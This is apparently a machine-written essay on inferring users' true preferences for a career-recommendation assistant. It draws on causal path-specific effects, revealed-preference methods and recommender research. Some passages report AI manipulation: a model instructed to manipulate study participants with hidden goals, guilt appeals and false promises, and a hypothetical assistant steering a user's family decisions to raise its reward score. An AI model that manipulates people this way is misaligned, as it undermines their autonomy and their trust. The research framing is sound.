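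Suppose the designers' chosen test counts only some of the routes by which restricted opportunities affected Lena's group as distortion. They then need to remove only part of the effect. A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's effect that travels only along chosen causal routes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) restate Pearl's 2001 definition in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The analyst picks a default value and a new value for the cause. The new value applies along the chosen routes, while the default still applies along all the others. The path-specific effect is the resulting change in the outcome.

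In the running example there are two routes:

opportunities → seeking promotion

opportunities → community ties → seeking promotion

Let O = 0 stand for restricted opportunities, which are the default here, and O = 1 for wide ones. T(o) is the ties a person would have with opportunities o, and Y(o, t) is 1 if she would seek promotion with opportunities o and ties t, and 0 if not. Then:

total effect = E[Y(1, T(1))] − E[Y(0, T(0))]

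effect along the direct route = E[Y(1, T(0))] − E[Y(0, T(0))]

effect through ties = E[Y(0, T(1))] − E[Y(0, T(0))]

The numbers come from the table of 1,000 people. Each calculation averages the share seeking promotion among people with close ties and the share among people without them, weighted by how common each group is.

| What changes to its value under wide opportunities | Calculation | Share seeking promotion |
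|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% | 26% |
| The direct route only | 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% | 46% |
| The route through ties only | 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 50% | 44% |
| Both routes | 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 70% | 64% |

The direct route accounts for 20 percentage points and the route through ties for 18, for a total effect of 38. The two parts add up only because, in this invented example, close ties matter equally to people with wide and restricted opportunities. If ties mattered more to people with wide opportunities, the parts would no longer sum to the total, and the analyst would have to decide where to put the difference.

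Both 46% and 64% assume that the two groups don't otherwise differ in ways that affect ambition. The 46% figure needs more:

1. Opportunities affect ties, and ties don't affect opportunities.
2. No unmeasured factor influences both ties and promotion-seeking. A homebody's temperament would do so, because it makes people stay close to their families and also avoid demanding jobs.
3. Once we know a person's ties, knowing what ties she would have had with different opportunities tells us nothing more about whether she would seek promotion. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody grows up twice.

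Even a perfect experiment can't always isolate the effect along the routes an analyst keeps. Farquhar and colleagues cite a result by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl about variables that lie on both a route she keeps and a route she removes. Going to college could be such a variable if wide opportunities make it more likely, and it both loosens people's ties and qualifies them for better posts. To hold ties fixed, the analyst would have to imagine a Lena with the qualifications she would have if she went to college, but the ties to her cousins she would have if she stayed at home. No experiment could create such a person. The analyst can still calculate the effect in a simulation, where she knows the rules that produce each outcome, or by adding assumptions about how the different versions of Lena are related.

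### When the ties formed, and whether they distort

Whether the family ties or the narrow opportunities came first is a factual question, which researchers can investigate by asking people when their ties formed or by following children as they grow up. Close families may have stayed in small towns that happened to have few employers. If so, the ties came first, wider opportunities would have left them unchanged, and the group would have reached 46%. The 64% figure would then not describe what these people would have done with wide opportunities, because it is calculated as if they also had other people's family ties.

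Suppose they find that the ties came later, because people with few prospects elsewhere grew closer to their neighbours. Then 46% and 64% are both correct, but they answer different questions. A designer who uses 64% counts Lena's attachment to her town as part of the distortion caused by her restricted opportunities. A designer who uses 46% treats the attachment as her own, however it arose, perhaps because it is part of what she wants. They can't settle who is right by finding out when the attachment formed, since a shortage of alternatives explains much of what people love, including their first language and often their home town.

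The same choice arises in research on discrimination, where analysts use path-specific effects to separate fair from unfair influences of race. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) points out that the method explicitly requires judgments about which causal paths are fair. In its example, Jamal, a Black pupil with a grade average of 3.7, applies for a job, and an analyst judges whether the employer treated him fairly by comparing him with a white counterpart, Greg. Greg might also have a 3.7, or a 3.9 if the analyst adjusts for the gap between Black and white pupils at Jamal's school, or a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby if she adjusts for the national gap. These gaps are equally factual, so the facts don't determine which Greg to use.

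The essay's next objection is that the causal apparatus may contribute little, because we change our labels for the routes whenever the results don't match our moral judgments. This is less convincing for Lena's group, since hardly anyone has a firm opinion about what share of a town ought to want promotion. Without one, designers can't adjust the labels until the figure looks right, but they also can't tell from the figure that they have mislabelled a route.

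### What the four tests imply for the group

None of the four tests yields a figure from the table alone, because the table doesn't record what people knew, how they live now or who restricted their opportunities. With some further facts, each test favours a different figure:

| Test | Routes it marks | Figure it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | Unnoticed adjustment to missing options | 46%, if this explains the whole direct route and none of the route through ties |
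| Colburn | Influences that work only while hidden | None, until someone finds out which influences were hidden |
| Khader | Any route from bad conditions to a preference that conflicts with basic flourishing | 26%, if people can live decently without promotion |
| Enoch | Routes that begin with an injustice to the person | 64%, if the restriction was unjust and both routes count; 26%, if it was bad luck |

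Elster's figure is lower if only part of the direct route is distortion. If unnoticed adjustment explains half of the route's 20 points, and sensible judgments about the jobs on offer explain the rest, removing the distortion brings the group to 36%. The figure is higher if some people also talked themselves into loving a town they couldn't leave.

On Colburn's test, any of the four shares in the earlier table could be right. People may know that their neighbours disapprove of ambition, and agree with them. In that case the route through ties isn't covert, but the direct route still might be.

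Under Khader's test, the preferences of the 26% don't count as distorted if an ordinary job is enough for a decent life. If some of the group can't heat their homes on their present wages and still don't want better-paid work, their preferences could count as distorted. The designers would then have to ask what these people would want in better conditions, and whether those conditions would have weakened their ties.

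The result of Enoch's test depends on who did what. Suppose an employer unlawfully refused to promote 300 of the 500 people, and a recession restricted the other 200. If the two subgroups are otherwise alike and both routes count, the adjusted share is 0.6 × 64% + 0.4 × 26%, or about 49%. Someone might argue that the government also wronged the 200 by refusing to pay for retraining. If that is right, the figure returns to 64%. More data on promotions would not settle whether the government wronged them, because that is a question about justice.

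Enoch's test is designed to show that a preference lacks a certain kind of authority. It doesn't follow that the preference the person would have had in a different life has that authority. A designer who replaces 26% with 64% assumes that it does. She could instead keep the 26% and treat it as less certain, or offer people in the group better openings and see how they respond.

### From the group to one person

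Even if the designers settle on 64%, they don't know which people would have wanted promotion. Of the 500 people with restricted opportunities, 130 are seeking promotion and 370 are not. With wide opportunities, 320 would seek it. If those 320 include all 130 present seekers, the other 190 come from the 370, so 51% of the 370 would have sought promotion. At the other extreme, a different childhood would have led all 130 to want something else, such as a career in music. All 320 would then come from the 370, and the share would be 86%.

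The true share of non-seekers who would have sought promotion is therefore between 51% and 86%. If the designers assume that wide opportunities never discourage anyone from seeking promotion, the share is exactly 51%. They can't check this assumption against the table, reasonable as it sounds, because the table shows each person in only one of the two lives.

The range is different for people like Lena if their ties stay as they are. Of the 400 people with restricted opportunities and close ties, 320 are not seeking promotion. With wide opportunities and the same ties, 160 of the 400 would seek it. By the same reasoning, between 80 and 160 of the 320 (25% to 50%) would have sought promotion. An assistant that assumed all 320 would have wanted it would be wrong about at least half of them.

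### Removing the incentive to influence

Farquhar and colleagues use path-specific effects to prevent future influence, whereas the career example uses them to discount past influence. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate interference with it can easily do harm. Political beliefs might be an example. There may be no defensible ranking of such beliefs, or people may not trust the designers to write one down. Farquhar and colleagues therefore remove the system's incentive to change these beliefs, which doesn't require telling it which ones are desirable.

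Their method scores each action a by

E[U(a, Z(ā))]

where U is the total reward, Z is the delicate part of the world, and ā is a default action. The system gets credit for an action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under the default. It can't gain by changing Z, because changes to Z don't affect its score. The default is another counterfactual baseline, and the designers have to choose it.

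They illustrate this with an agent that wants an ice cream. The long path to it is worth 1, because the ice cream melts on the way. The short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. The modified agent evaluates the short path as though the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path. The method removes a motive for harm without making the agent care what happens to the person.

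Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. In the simulation, users become more interested in whatever they see, and those who click become more likely to return. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as not delicate. Three versions of the method slowed the drift in preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and no effect on how loyalty changed. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when recommendations were completely random. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is enough only where side effects are unlikely to be harmful, which they think is hard to prove.

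They acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical decision. They made that decision themselves for the simulation, assuming that a company shouldn't try to influence what users like but may win their loyalty with good service. That assumption is reasonable for a news site, but on a companionship app, users' loyalty may itself need protection from the company's influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several studies in which products optimised for engagement fostered psychological dependence.

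Suppose Lena's employer pays for the career assistant, and the system scores a point for every promotion that someone accepts. The designers label her preferences, but not her family arrangements, as delicate. The system has no incentive to make her more ambitious, but it could still raise its score by persuading her to move her mother into a care home so that she has time for a bigger job. She might consider this a far worse interference than a little encouragement to be ambitious, and the employer might not have thought of her mother when the system was set up.

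### How evaluations of language models draw the line

Developers who test language models for manipulation have to separate acceptable from unacceptable influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by how the influence works. It defines rational persuasion as having transparent goals and offering facts and reasons that the person can examine. Manipulation bypasses the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information, and the paper counts this as a harm even if it fails to change the person's mind. The researchers assess harmful outcomes separately, measuring changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy.

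The Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, with tasks about public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Others talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive and had no instructions to manipulate. A control group read information cards. In the policy conversations, a second language model looked for eight cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of those from the other model.

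The model did not reliably influence people more when it used more cues. On public policy, its two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning other groups was associated with more. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure process and outcome separately, and their results support this.

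The list of cues is narrower than the definition. Under the definition, rational persuasion has transparent goals, but both versions of the model concealed their goal. More than 90% of the responses from the model without manipulative instructions contained no cues, yet the hidden goal could make every one of those conversations suspect. A cue can also be a good reason. If an assistant reminds Lena that her mother would be alone in the evenings, a judge might record an appeal to guilt, but that fact may matter most to her.

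*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) mentions unfair and non-transparent influence in its definition, but counts any significant shift of opinion as successful persuasion and manipulation. By this measure, six models succeeded between 82.2% and 98.8% of the time. The measure would also count it as a success when GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, an effect the *International AI Safety Report* describes as arguably beneficial. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) is closer to Colburn's test, defining manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgments, often covertly.

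Whether an influence is manipulative can depend on its motive, according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026). An AI agent that nudges someone to stand up because her vital signs suggest a health risk may be supporting her interests. The same nudge may be manipulative if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's rules about her behaviour. The message is the same in both cases, so a judge who reads only the conversation couldn't tell them apart.

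The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. Developers could train models to promote users' autonomy, but the report notes that they would first have to define autonomy, a contested concept. It also says that measures against manipulation will probably restrict some beneficial educational and emotional uses of AI.

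## Which signals to trust as evidence of value

Lena presses "not interested" on every management job in the career assistant, opens the app each week, and has left alerts about promotions switched off. Any of these could show what she values, and so could her answers to a survey, but no direct record of her values exists.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone can't establish how observed signals relate to value. The designers have to assume this relation for at least one signal, for example that people rarely save adverts for jobs they don't want. The assistant can then interpret other signals by how often they occur together with this anchor signal.

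### The "See less often" button

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, chose an anchor for notifications on Twitter. Platforms usually rank content by a weighted sum of clicks, replies and other engagement, and somebody has to pick the weights. But people also reply to posts that make them angry, and click on things just to find out what they are. Milli and colleagues therefore represent value by a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values a notification and 0 if she doesn't, and try to calculate

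P(V = 1 | everything the user did)

Their anchor is a button marked "See less often". They assume that users never press it on a notification they value:

P(V = 1 | pressed "See less often") = 0

This probability could not be estimated from Twitter's records, since they don't contain V. The button also has to meet three conditions. Whether people press it must depend on value, whatever else they have done. Pressing it must not affect their other recorded behaviour, which is plausible if pressing it is usually the last thing they do. A press must be equally good evidence about value whether or not the user opened the notification first.

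A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the method works. Suppose a platform's algorithm chose 1,000 notifications. Users opened 300 of them and pressed "See less often" on 50, including 24 they had opened. The platform also sent some notifications at random, and users opened 24% of those.

1. Assume that users value half of the 1,000 notifications, which leaves 500 that they don't value.
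2. Assume that users value none of the random notifications. The random ones then show how often people open something they don't value, so users opened 24% of the 500, or 120. They valued the other 180 of the 300 they opened, which is 60%.
3. Assume that nobody presses the button on a notification she values. All 24 presses on opened notifications then came from those 120, a rate of 20%.
4. Use this rate to interpret other behaviour. Suppose users replied to 100 of the notifications they opened, and pressed the button on 2 of these. If replying doesn't itself change the chance of a press, 2 presses imply 10 notifications that users didn't value, so they valued 90% of those they replied to.

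The figure for opening comes from the first two assumptions, so it doesn't depend on the button. Milli and colleagues made both assumptions for Twitter, and they say that the first only rescales the results. The second matters more, because the figure for opening would rise from 60% to 67% if users valued 20% of the random notifications instead of none. They describe this part of their method as a rough estimate that needs care. For example, an algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them than random selection does without sending anything more valuable.

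### What the network adds

The anchor works only together with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows represent which variables depend directly on which others. Milli and colleagues fitted three networks to three days of data on Twitter's algorithmic notifications. The simplest assumes that all behaviours are unrelated once we know whether the user values the notification. Another includes the steps the app requires, such as opening a notification before replying to it. The full network adds arrows from clicking and opening to "See less often". The table gives the estimated probability that a user values a notification, given one thing she did:

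| What the user did | Simplest network | Required steps only | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opted out of notifications | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clicked on it in the app | 0% | 31.6% | 65.2% |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0% | 44.2% | 68.5% |
| Watched the video | 0% | 25.4% | 77.2% |
| Followed a link | 0% | 32.0% | 83.6% |
| Replied | 35.8% | 57.0% | 93.2% |

The starting probability was 50%, so without the extra arrows, watching the video would count as evidence that the user did not value the notification. The invented numbers show why. Users pressed the button on 50 of the 500 notifications they didn't value, or 10%. If opening a notification didn't affect whether users pressed the button, 24 presses on the 300 opened notifications would imply that users didn't value 240 of them and valued only 60, or 20%. With 36 presses, the same calculation would imply that users didn't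 value 360 of the 300, which would make the probability of value negative. Most of the simplest network's estimates were negative, and Milli and colleagues set them to zero.

Milli and colleagues found that users were more likely to press the button after clicking or opening a notification, probably because they wanted to see what it was about first. This is a good reason to add the arrows to the network. However, the researchers looked for this pattern because they expected every behaviour except opting out to raise the probability of value. The final estimates match that expectation partly because the researchers revised the network until they did.

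Milli and colleagues write that the anchor, together with the structure of the network, "is what gives 'value' its meaning", and that designers can use both to give the term subtly different meanings. They rejected the Favorite button as an anchor because people also use it to bookmark a post or to end a conversation.

"See less often" can also be a misleading signal. A nurse may value every alert about her sister's posts but press the button because her phone keeps buzzing during her shift. A man who spends his evenings writing furious replies, and regrets it every morning, may never press it. Milli and colleagues gave angry replies as a reason to distrust engagement, yet their model treats a reply as strong evidence of value, which may be right on average but wrong for this man.

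If the career assistant used the "not interested" button as its anchor, it would conclude that Lena doesn't value management jobs. This probably describes what she wants today correctly. But people whose preferences have adapted press the button just as sincerely as people who never wanted the job, so the assistant can't use this anchor to tell them apart.

### Coming back as a sign of usefulness

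A button records a reaction to one item. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, instead look at whether people return to a platform. They borrow psychology's distinction between System 1, which is fast and impulsive, and System 2, which is slow and considers long-term goals. Both can influence how long someone scrolls, so the platform can't easily tell how much of that time the person would be glad to have spent. Agarwal and colleagues reason that a useful session keeps bringing people back for a long time, while the pull of clickbait soon fades.

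Their model is a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Here the events are a user's visits, and her rate of visiting at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

The constant μ is the rate at which she would visit anyway, and the sum covers her past visits, each at a time t′. α₁ is the expected number of further visits that a past visit triggers through impulse, which Agarwal and colleagues call moreishness, and α₂ is the expected number it triggers through utility. Both depend on what she saw, but each uses a separate list of her tastes, which the system has to estimate. β₁ and β₂ determine how fast the two effects fade.

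Suppose β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1 per day. After a mostly moreish session, with α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, impulse accounts for 94% of the extra pull to return immediately afterwards. Two days later it accounts for 4% of what remains, so late returns are mostly evidence about utility.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, only one set of tastes and fading speeds fits the pattern of returns that the model generates. The proof uses the fact that the sum of two exponential curves fading at different speeds can be split in only one way. The main conditions are that the speeds differ, that the content varies enough to reveal all of the user's tastes, and that what she sees doesn't depend on when she visited before. The last condition is hard to meet when a recommender updates itself after every visit.

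The theorem separates a fast effect from a slow one. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the slow effect is utility by requiring β₂ to be smaller than β₁. If they had called the slow effect moreishness, their model would predict the same visits.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who behave as the model assumes. It recovered their tastes well when the two speeds were far apart and badly when they were equal. Choosing items by estimated utility achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation, while choosing them by both kinds of taste together achieved only about half as much when the two kinds conflicted even slightly. These tests show that the method works if the model is true. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested it in a real setting, that it leaves out long-term addiction, and that people may keep returning while their long-term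 goals go unmet. They cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention are positively correlated, and they expect return visits to be, on the whole, a better guide than engagement.

Someone may open the same gossip site every morning for ten years purely from habit. Because his visits don't fade, the model could wrongly infer that the site has utility for him. The model could also underrate the career assistant's value to the user the assistant helps most, who finds the right job in a week and never needs the app again. Lena returns every week, but perhaps only because none of the assistant's suggestions have worked out.

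Developers of AI assistants use this signal as well. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It also says it cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about clicks or time spent. These aims can conflict. Someone who has solved her problem may have no reason to return, and a lonely person may return every day because he has come to depend on the conversations.

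### Choosing the same way under every default

Economists have a different way to decide which choices to trust. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study choices that depend on a frame, a feature of the presentation that shouldn't affect what people prefer, such as which option is the default. They trust the choices of people who would choose the same option under every frame studied.

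Suppose the career assistant has a setting for alerts about promotions, and the company switches them on by default for a random half of its users. Call receiving the alerts A and not receiving them B. When A is the default, 80% of users end up with A; when B is the default, 50% do. Each user sees only one of the two defaults, so the company can't tell from her choice alone whether she would have chosen differently under the other. Goldin and Reck can still work out how many people are consistent, using four assumptions:

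1. The default doesn't change what people prefer.
2. Which default a person sees is unrelated to how she would choose, as when the company assigns it at random.
3. People who would choose the same option under both defaults prefer that option.
4. The default only ever pulls people towards itself.

The 50% who choose A even when B is the default would then also choose A if it were the default. By the same reasoning, the 20% who choose B when A is the default would choose B either way. So 70% of users choose consistently, and

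share of consistent users who prefer A = 50 / (50 + 20) ≈ 71%

The other 30% take whatever the default is, so their choices don't reveal which option they prefer. If all of them prefer B, the share of all users who prefer A is 50%. If all of them prefer A, it is 80%. Without a further assumption about these people, the true share could be anywhere in between.

The fourth assumption fails if some users reject whatever the company has preselected. Up to 20% of users could be doing this, because 20% choose B when A is the default. If the full 20% do, only 30% of users choose A consistently, nobody chooses B consistently, and the share who prefer A could be from 30% to 100%.

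One way to narrow the range is to assume that people who follow the default have the same preferences as everyone else, which gives 71% for the whole population. Goldin and Reck tested this kind of assumption with data from an American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its pension plan in 1998. Enrolment among new employees rose from 49.1% to 85.9% after the change. Under the four assumptions, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of these preferred to enrol. But groups with more consistent choosers also had more people who preferred enrolment, so people who followed the default were probably less likely to want the pension.

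The estimate for the whole workforce depends on how the analyst assumes consistent and inconsistent employees differ. If both groups are equally likely to prefer enrolment, 77.7% of employees prefer to enrol. If that holds only among employees with the same pay, age, sex and race, the figure is 75.0%. Goldin and Reck's third model, in which people within each of these demographic and pay groups override the default when they have enough at stake, gives 69.2%. All three estimates fit the observed choices, which allow anything from 49.1% to 85.9%.

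New evidence can also help. Suppose the company makes the alert setting easier to change, and this doesn't alter anyone's preferences or make anyone less consistent. Now 55% choose A when B is the default, and 35% choose B when A is the default. The share who follow the default has fallen from 30% to 10%. Of the 20% who have become consistent, a quarter chose A. The possible range for the share of all users who prefer A has narrowed to between 55% and 65%.

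It is less clear that someone who follows the default has made a mistake. She may take a preselected option as advice from people who know more than she does. Goldin and Reck think this is unlikely for pensions, because employees who joined before the default changed did not move their contributions to the new rate. It is harder to rule out when an assistant presents itself as a career expert. Goldin and Reck also mention the view that people whose choices depend on the frame have no preference that matters on that question. On that view, the analysis can stop at 71%, because no figure is missing for the other 30%.

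Lena would switch the alerts off whatever the default was. The method therefore counts her among the 20% who prefer B, although she may have learned as a child that such jobs weren't for people like her. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their third assumption fails when a bias affects people in the same way under every frame. Comparing choices under different defaults can remove the effect of the default, but not the effect of an upbringing that influences choices under both defaults.

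### From choices to welfare

The signals also differ in what they are meant to show. Goldin and Reck define a preference by how well an option furthers the person's objectives, whatever those may be. Agarwal and colleagues look for the utility that serves a person's long-term goals, and Milli and colleagues let the designer decide what "value" means. Any of these could differ from what makes someone's life go better.

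Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommender systems lacks a coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. Researchers commonly say that recommenders estimate users' preferences to find items that are good for those users. Khosrowi and Beck point out that this justifies the systems by their effect on welfare, and measures welfare by whether preferences are satisfied. In their view, most researchers give no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare, and instead refer vaguely to economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since overturned.

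The criticism applies more to some of the methods described here than to others. Milli and colleagues ask the designer to state what value means rather than equating it with engagement, which is more than most recommender research does. But they offer no theory of welfare for choosing an anchor. Agarwal and colleagues do say which part of behaviour they think serves people's goals, although they call their two systems a simplification of the psychology.

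No direct reply to Khosrowi and Beck seems to have appeared. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, make a similar complaint and try to address it in recommendations about where to go. They define net utility as the benefit of an activity minus the disutility of getting there. Under one of their two rules, the system recommends an outing only if it is likely enough to have a net utility of at least zero. Under the other, it does so only if the user's expected regret, meaning how much better her best alternative would have been, is small enough. If no outing passes, the system recommends nothing.

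Suppose a restaurant across town is worth 8 to a user and getting there subtracts 5, while a nearby café is worth 5 and getting there subtracts 1. The restaurant passes the first rule with a net utility of 3, but its regret is 1 because the café's net utility is 4. Uğurel and Yabe say that regret compares a recommendation with what the user would have chosen on her own, but their formula uses the best option available. If she would have gone to a bar with a net utility of 2, the restaurant improves her evening by 1, yet the formula still gives a regret of 1. So even here, choice and welfare need to be separated. Uğurel and Yabe test their rules on simulated travellers whose preferences they set themselves. A real recommender would have to estimate the benefit of a meal from clicks, ratings or return visits, and would again need an anchor.

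Another possible reply to Khosrowi and Beck is that researchers can measure something before they have a finished theory of it. Psychologists measure depression while still disagreeing about what it is, and check new questionnaires against older ones. Milli and colleagues recommend similar checks for their measure of value. Designers can ask users why they pressed a button, compare the results with surveys about what people value, and watch whether more people complain or quit after the system starts using the measure. Such checks can expose a bad anchor, as they did with Favorite.

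These checks are less helpful when the same influence affects every signal. Lena presses "not interested" on management jobs, might say in a survey that she is content, and hasn't complained or quit, so most of the checks would agree. Asking her why she presses the button is more promising. She might answer that the hours are terrible, or that nobody she grew up with has ever had a job like that.

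## Whether these choices are value judgments or questions of fact

Lena's reason for pressing "not interested" would be a new fact, and new facts settle many arguments about what people value. How many they can settle depends on how much of the designers' work rests on value judgments. Some philosophers hold that values influence only which question a researcher asks. At the other extreme, *Whose Preferences?*, part of a Stanford course on machine learning, teaches that every technical choice in learning from preferences is a value choice.

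### A test for disputed assumptions

Suppose two of the career assistant's designers, Priya and Tom, disagree about an assumption. To find out what kind of disagreement this is, we can imagine that a perfectly reliable source told them how any change they could describe, including a different childhood, would affect each user. If this ended the argument, they were disagreeing about facts, and if it didn't, they need something other than causal evidence to settle it.

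| Assumption | What causal evidence could settle | What could remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment: a reward model should ignore the length of an answer | How much length alone affects which answer people choose | Whether liking a long answer for its length is part of what a user wants |
| Baseline: the right comparison for Lena is a childhood with wide opportunities | What she would have wanted after that childhood, and what she would want after three years of real openings | Which of these should guide the advice she gets |
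| Distortion: the system should discount the effect of a hidden influence | Whether the influence would stop working once she knew about it | Whether being hidden makes an influence illegitimate |
| Trusted signal: nobody presses "not interested" on a job she values | Why people press it, and whether they later regret it | Whether "values" means wanting the job now or being glad of it in a year |

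People who disagree about what a signal shows may be disagreeing about a fact or making different value judgments. Suppose a nurse presses "See less often" on alerts about her sister's posts. Tom might think she doesn't value the alerts, while Priya thinks she does. If they learn that the nurse presses it only because her phone buzzes during her shift, they can agree that she values the alerts and send them in the evening. It is harder to settle what a man values if he writes furious replies every night and regrets them every morning. Priya and Tom could know exactly what provokes him and how he will feel tomorrow, and still disagree about whether the replies or the regrets show what he values.

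A disagreement that survives the test isn't always about values. Two designers could agree on how belief and attendance at Mass affect Maria's choice of shifts, but disagree about whether someone who stops attending has lost her faith. How Catholics use the word "faith" is some evidence about that. The designers should therefore also ask whether any other kind of fact would settle their disagreement. If none would, the assumption is normative.

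The test can also miss values that the whole design team shares. If everyone on the team thinks that wanting promotion is healthy, nobody will object when the team treats contentment as what needs explaining. The team would have to imagine a well-informed critic, perhaps one of Lena's cousins, and ask whether she would still disagree.

### If values only choose the question

Someone who wants to keep values out of science could accept the whole table and still insist that causal structure is factual. What anyone thinks is good doesn't affect whether wider opportunities would raise the share of Lena's group seeking promotion to 46%. On this view, values determine which effect the designers calculate, but not its size.

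Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, defends a similar view about research on well-being. He is responding to Alexandrova (2018), who in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* calls claims such as "long commutes are associated with lower well-being" mixed claims. A mixed claim states a causal or statistical relation that researchers can test, but the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. Psychologists measure well-being as a balance of good feelings over bad ones, as satisfaction with life, or as good functioning, and choosing among these measures involves a view of what is good for people. "64% of Lena's group really want promotion" is also a mixed claim, because "really" presupposes a view about which influences to remove.

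Peters thinks researchers can restate mixed claims as conditionals, an approach he and Alexandrova trace to the philosopher Ernest Nagel. A researcher could say that if well-being is satisfaction with life, then long commutes are associated with lower well-being. People who reject that definition could still accept the result. Similarly, Priya could say that if the right comparison is a childhood with wide opportunities and unchanged community ties, the figure for Lena's group is 46%. Tom could agree and still think that comparison is wrong.

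Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose the definition that follows the "if". Peters answers that a researcher might choose one simply because nobody has studied it yet, which requires no view about what is good for people. This is a fair answer for a researcher, but it doesn't work for the career assistant. The assistant has to put some job at the top of Lena's list, so someone must decide which comparison is right for her.

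Alexandrova also argues that value decisions recur throughout a study. Researchers who define well-being as authentic happiness must then say what authenticity is and how to measure it. Priya would similarly have to decide which ties to keep fixed and how much family contact makes a tie close. She could list all these decisions after the "if", but the list would be long.

Peters suggests that defining concepts might come before science rather than be part of it, and he notes that where we draw this line is itself a value judgment. Someone who thinks values only choose the question can therefore agree that choosing a baseline is a value judgment, but deny that values play any further role. Where the line falls matters little to Lena, because the company gives her the definition and the calculation together as one recommendation.

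### Values in the choice of variables

Every causal model lets some variables change and holds others fixed, and Statham (2018) argues in *Normative commitments, causal structure, and policy disagreement* that people's values affect which ones they hold fixed. Statham studies the debate about whether alternative energy could replace fossil fuels. For example, someone who thinks the government shouldn't subsidise wind and solar power may not treat subsidies as something that could change. A switch to renewables can then look less feasible to them than to someone who would consider higher subsidies.

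Suppose management jobs in Lena's town involve night shifts. Tom thinks employers should be free to set their own hours, so he leaves hours out of his diagram. He finds that 26% of Lena's group are seeking promotion and looks to their upbringing for an explanation. Priya thinks employers should change the hours, so she includes them and finds that 41% would seek promotion if the jobs had day shifts. Both figures are correct, but Tom's diagram makes reluctance to seek promotion look more like a fact about the group's members than Priya's does.

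Priya and Tom could therefore agree on every effect in Tom's diagram without considering the effect that matters most to Priya. The test works only if they agree on the effects of changing anything either of them thinks is worth changing.

Even this wouldn't end every dispute, because people's values also affect how they measure some variables. Statham thinks there is probably no value-neutral way to measure the environmental and health costs of energy. The same is true of "opportunity". There might be twelve management openings within an hour of Lena's home, but only two that she could take while looking after her mother. Priya and Tom could agree about the effects of adding either kind of opening and still disagree about which number measures Lena's opportunities.

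In extreme cases, according to Statham, people disagree about which causal structure ought to exist. The career assistant's designers might assume that promotion means moving away, because it currently does. They would then interpret Lena's decision to stay near her cousins as evidence that she only weakly wants promotion. In a company that let managers work from any town, the same desire for promotion might lead her to apply.

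Statham gives designers good reason to look for value judgments in their list of variables as well as in their question. But the argument doesn't imply that causal effects depend on values, because Statham treats the choice of model as a question about how to reason, not about what causation is. Once the hours are in the diagram, the difference between 26% and 41% is as factual as any other effect.

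### Deciding what caused an event

Values also influence which of several factors people call the cause. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, discuss an experiment about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors may not, though they often do. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), participants gave an average rating of 5.2 to the statement that Professor Smith caused the problem, and 2.8 to the same statement about the assistant. Yet the causal structure is the same for both:

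no pens left = the professor takes one AND the assistant takes one

If either had left a pen, there would have been no problem.

Participants might just have been blaming the professor. To check this, Hitchcock and Knobe surveyed 3,422 people, including 327 philosophers, using stories in which nobody was to blame. In one, a patient can get a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign for it. The doctor signs despite a hospital policy against using the drug for the patient's problem, and the patient recovers. Participants rated the doctor's decision 3.9 as a cause of the recovery and the pharmacist's 2.5. In another story, a machine short-circuits when two wires touch the battery. Participants rated the wire that wasn't supposed to be there 4.9 and the other wire 2.7. Philosophers' answers followed the same pattern.

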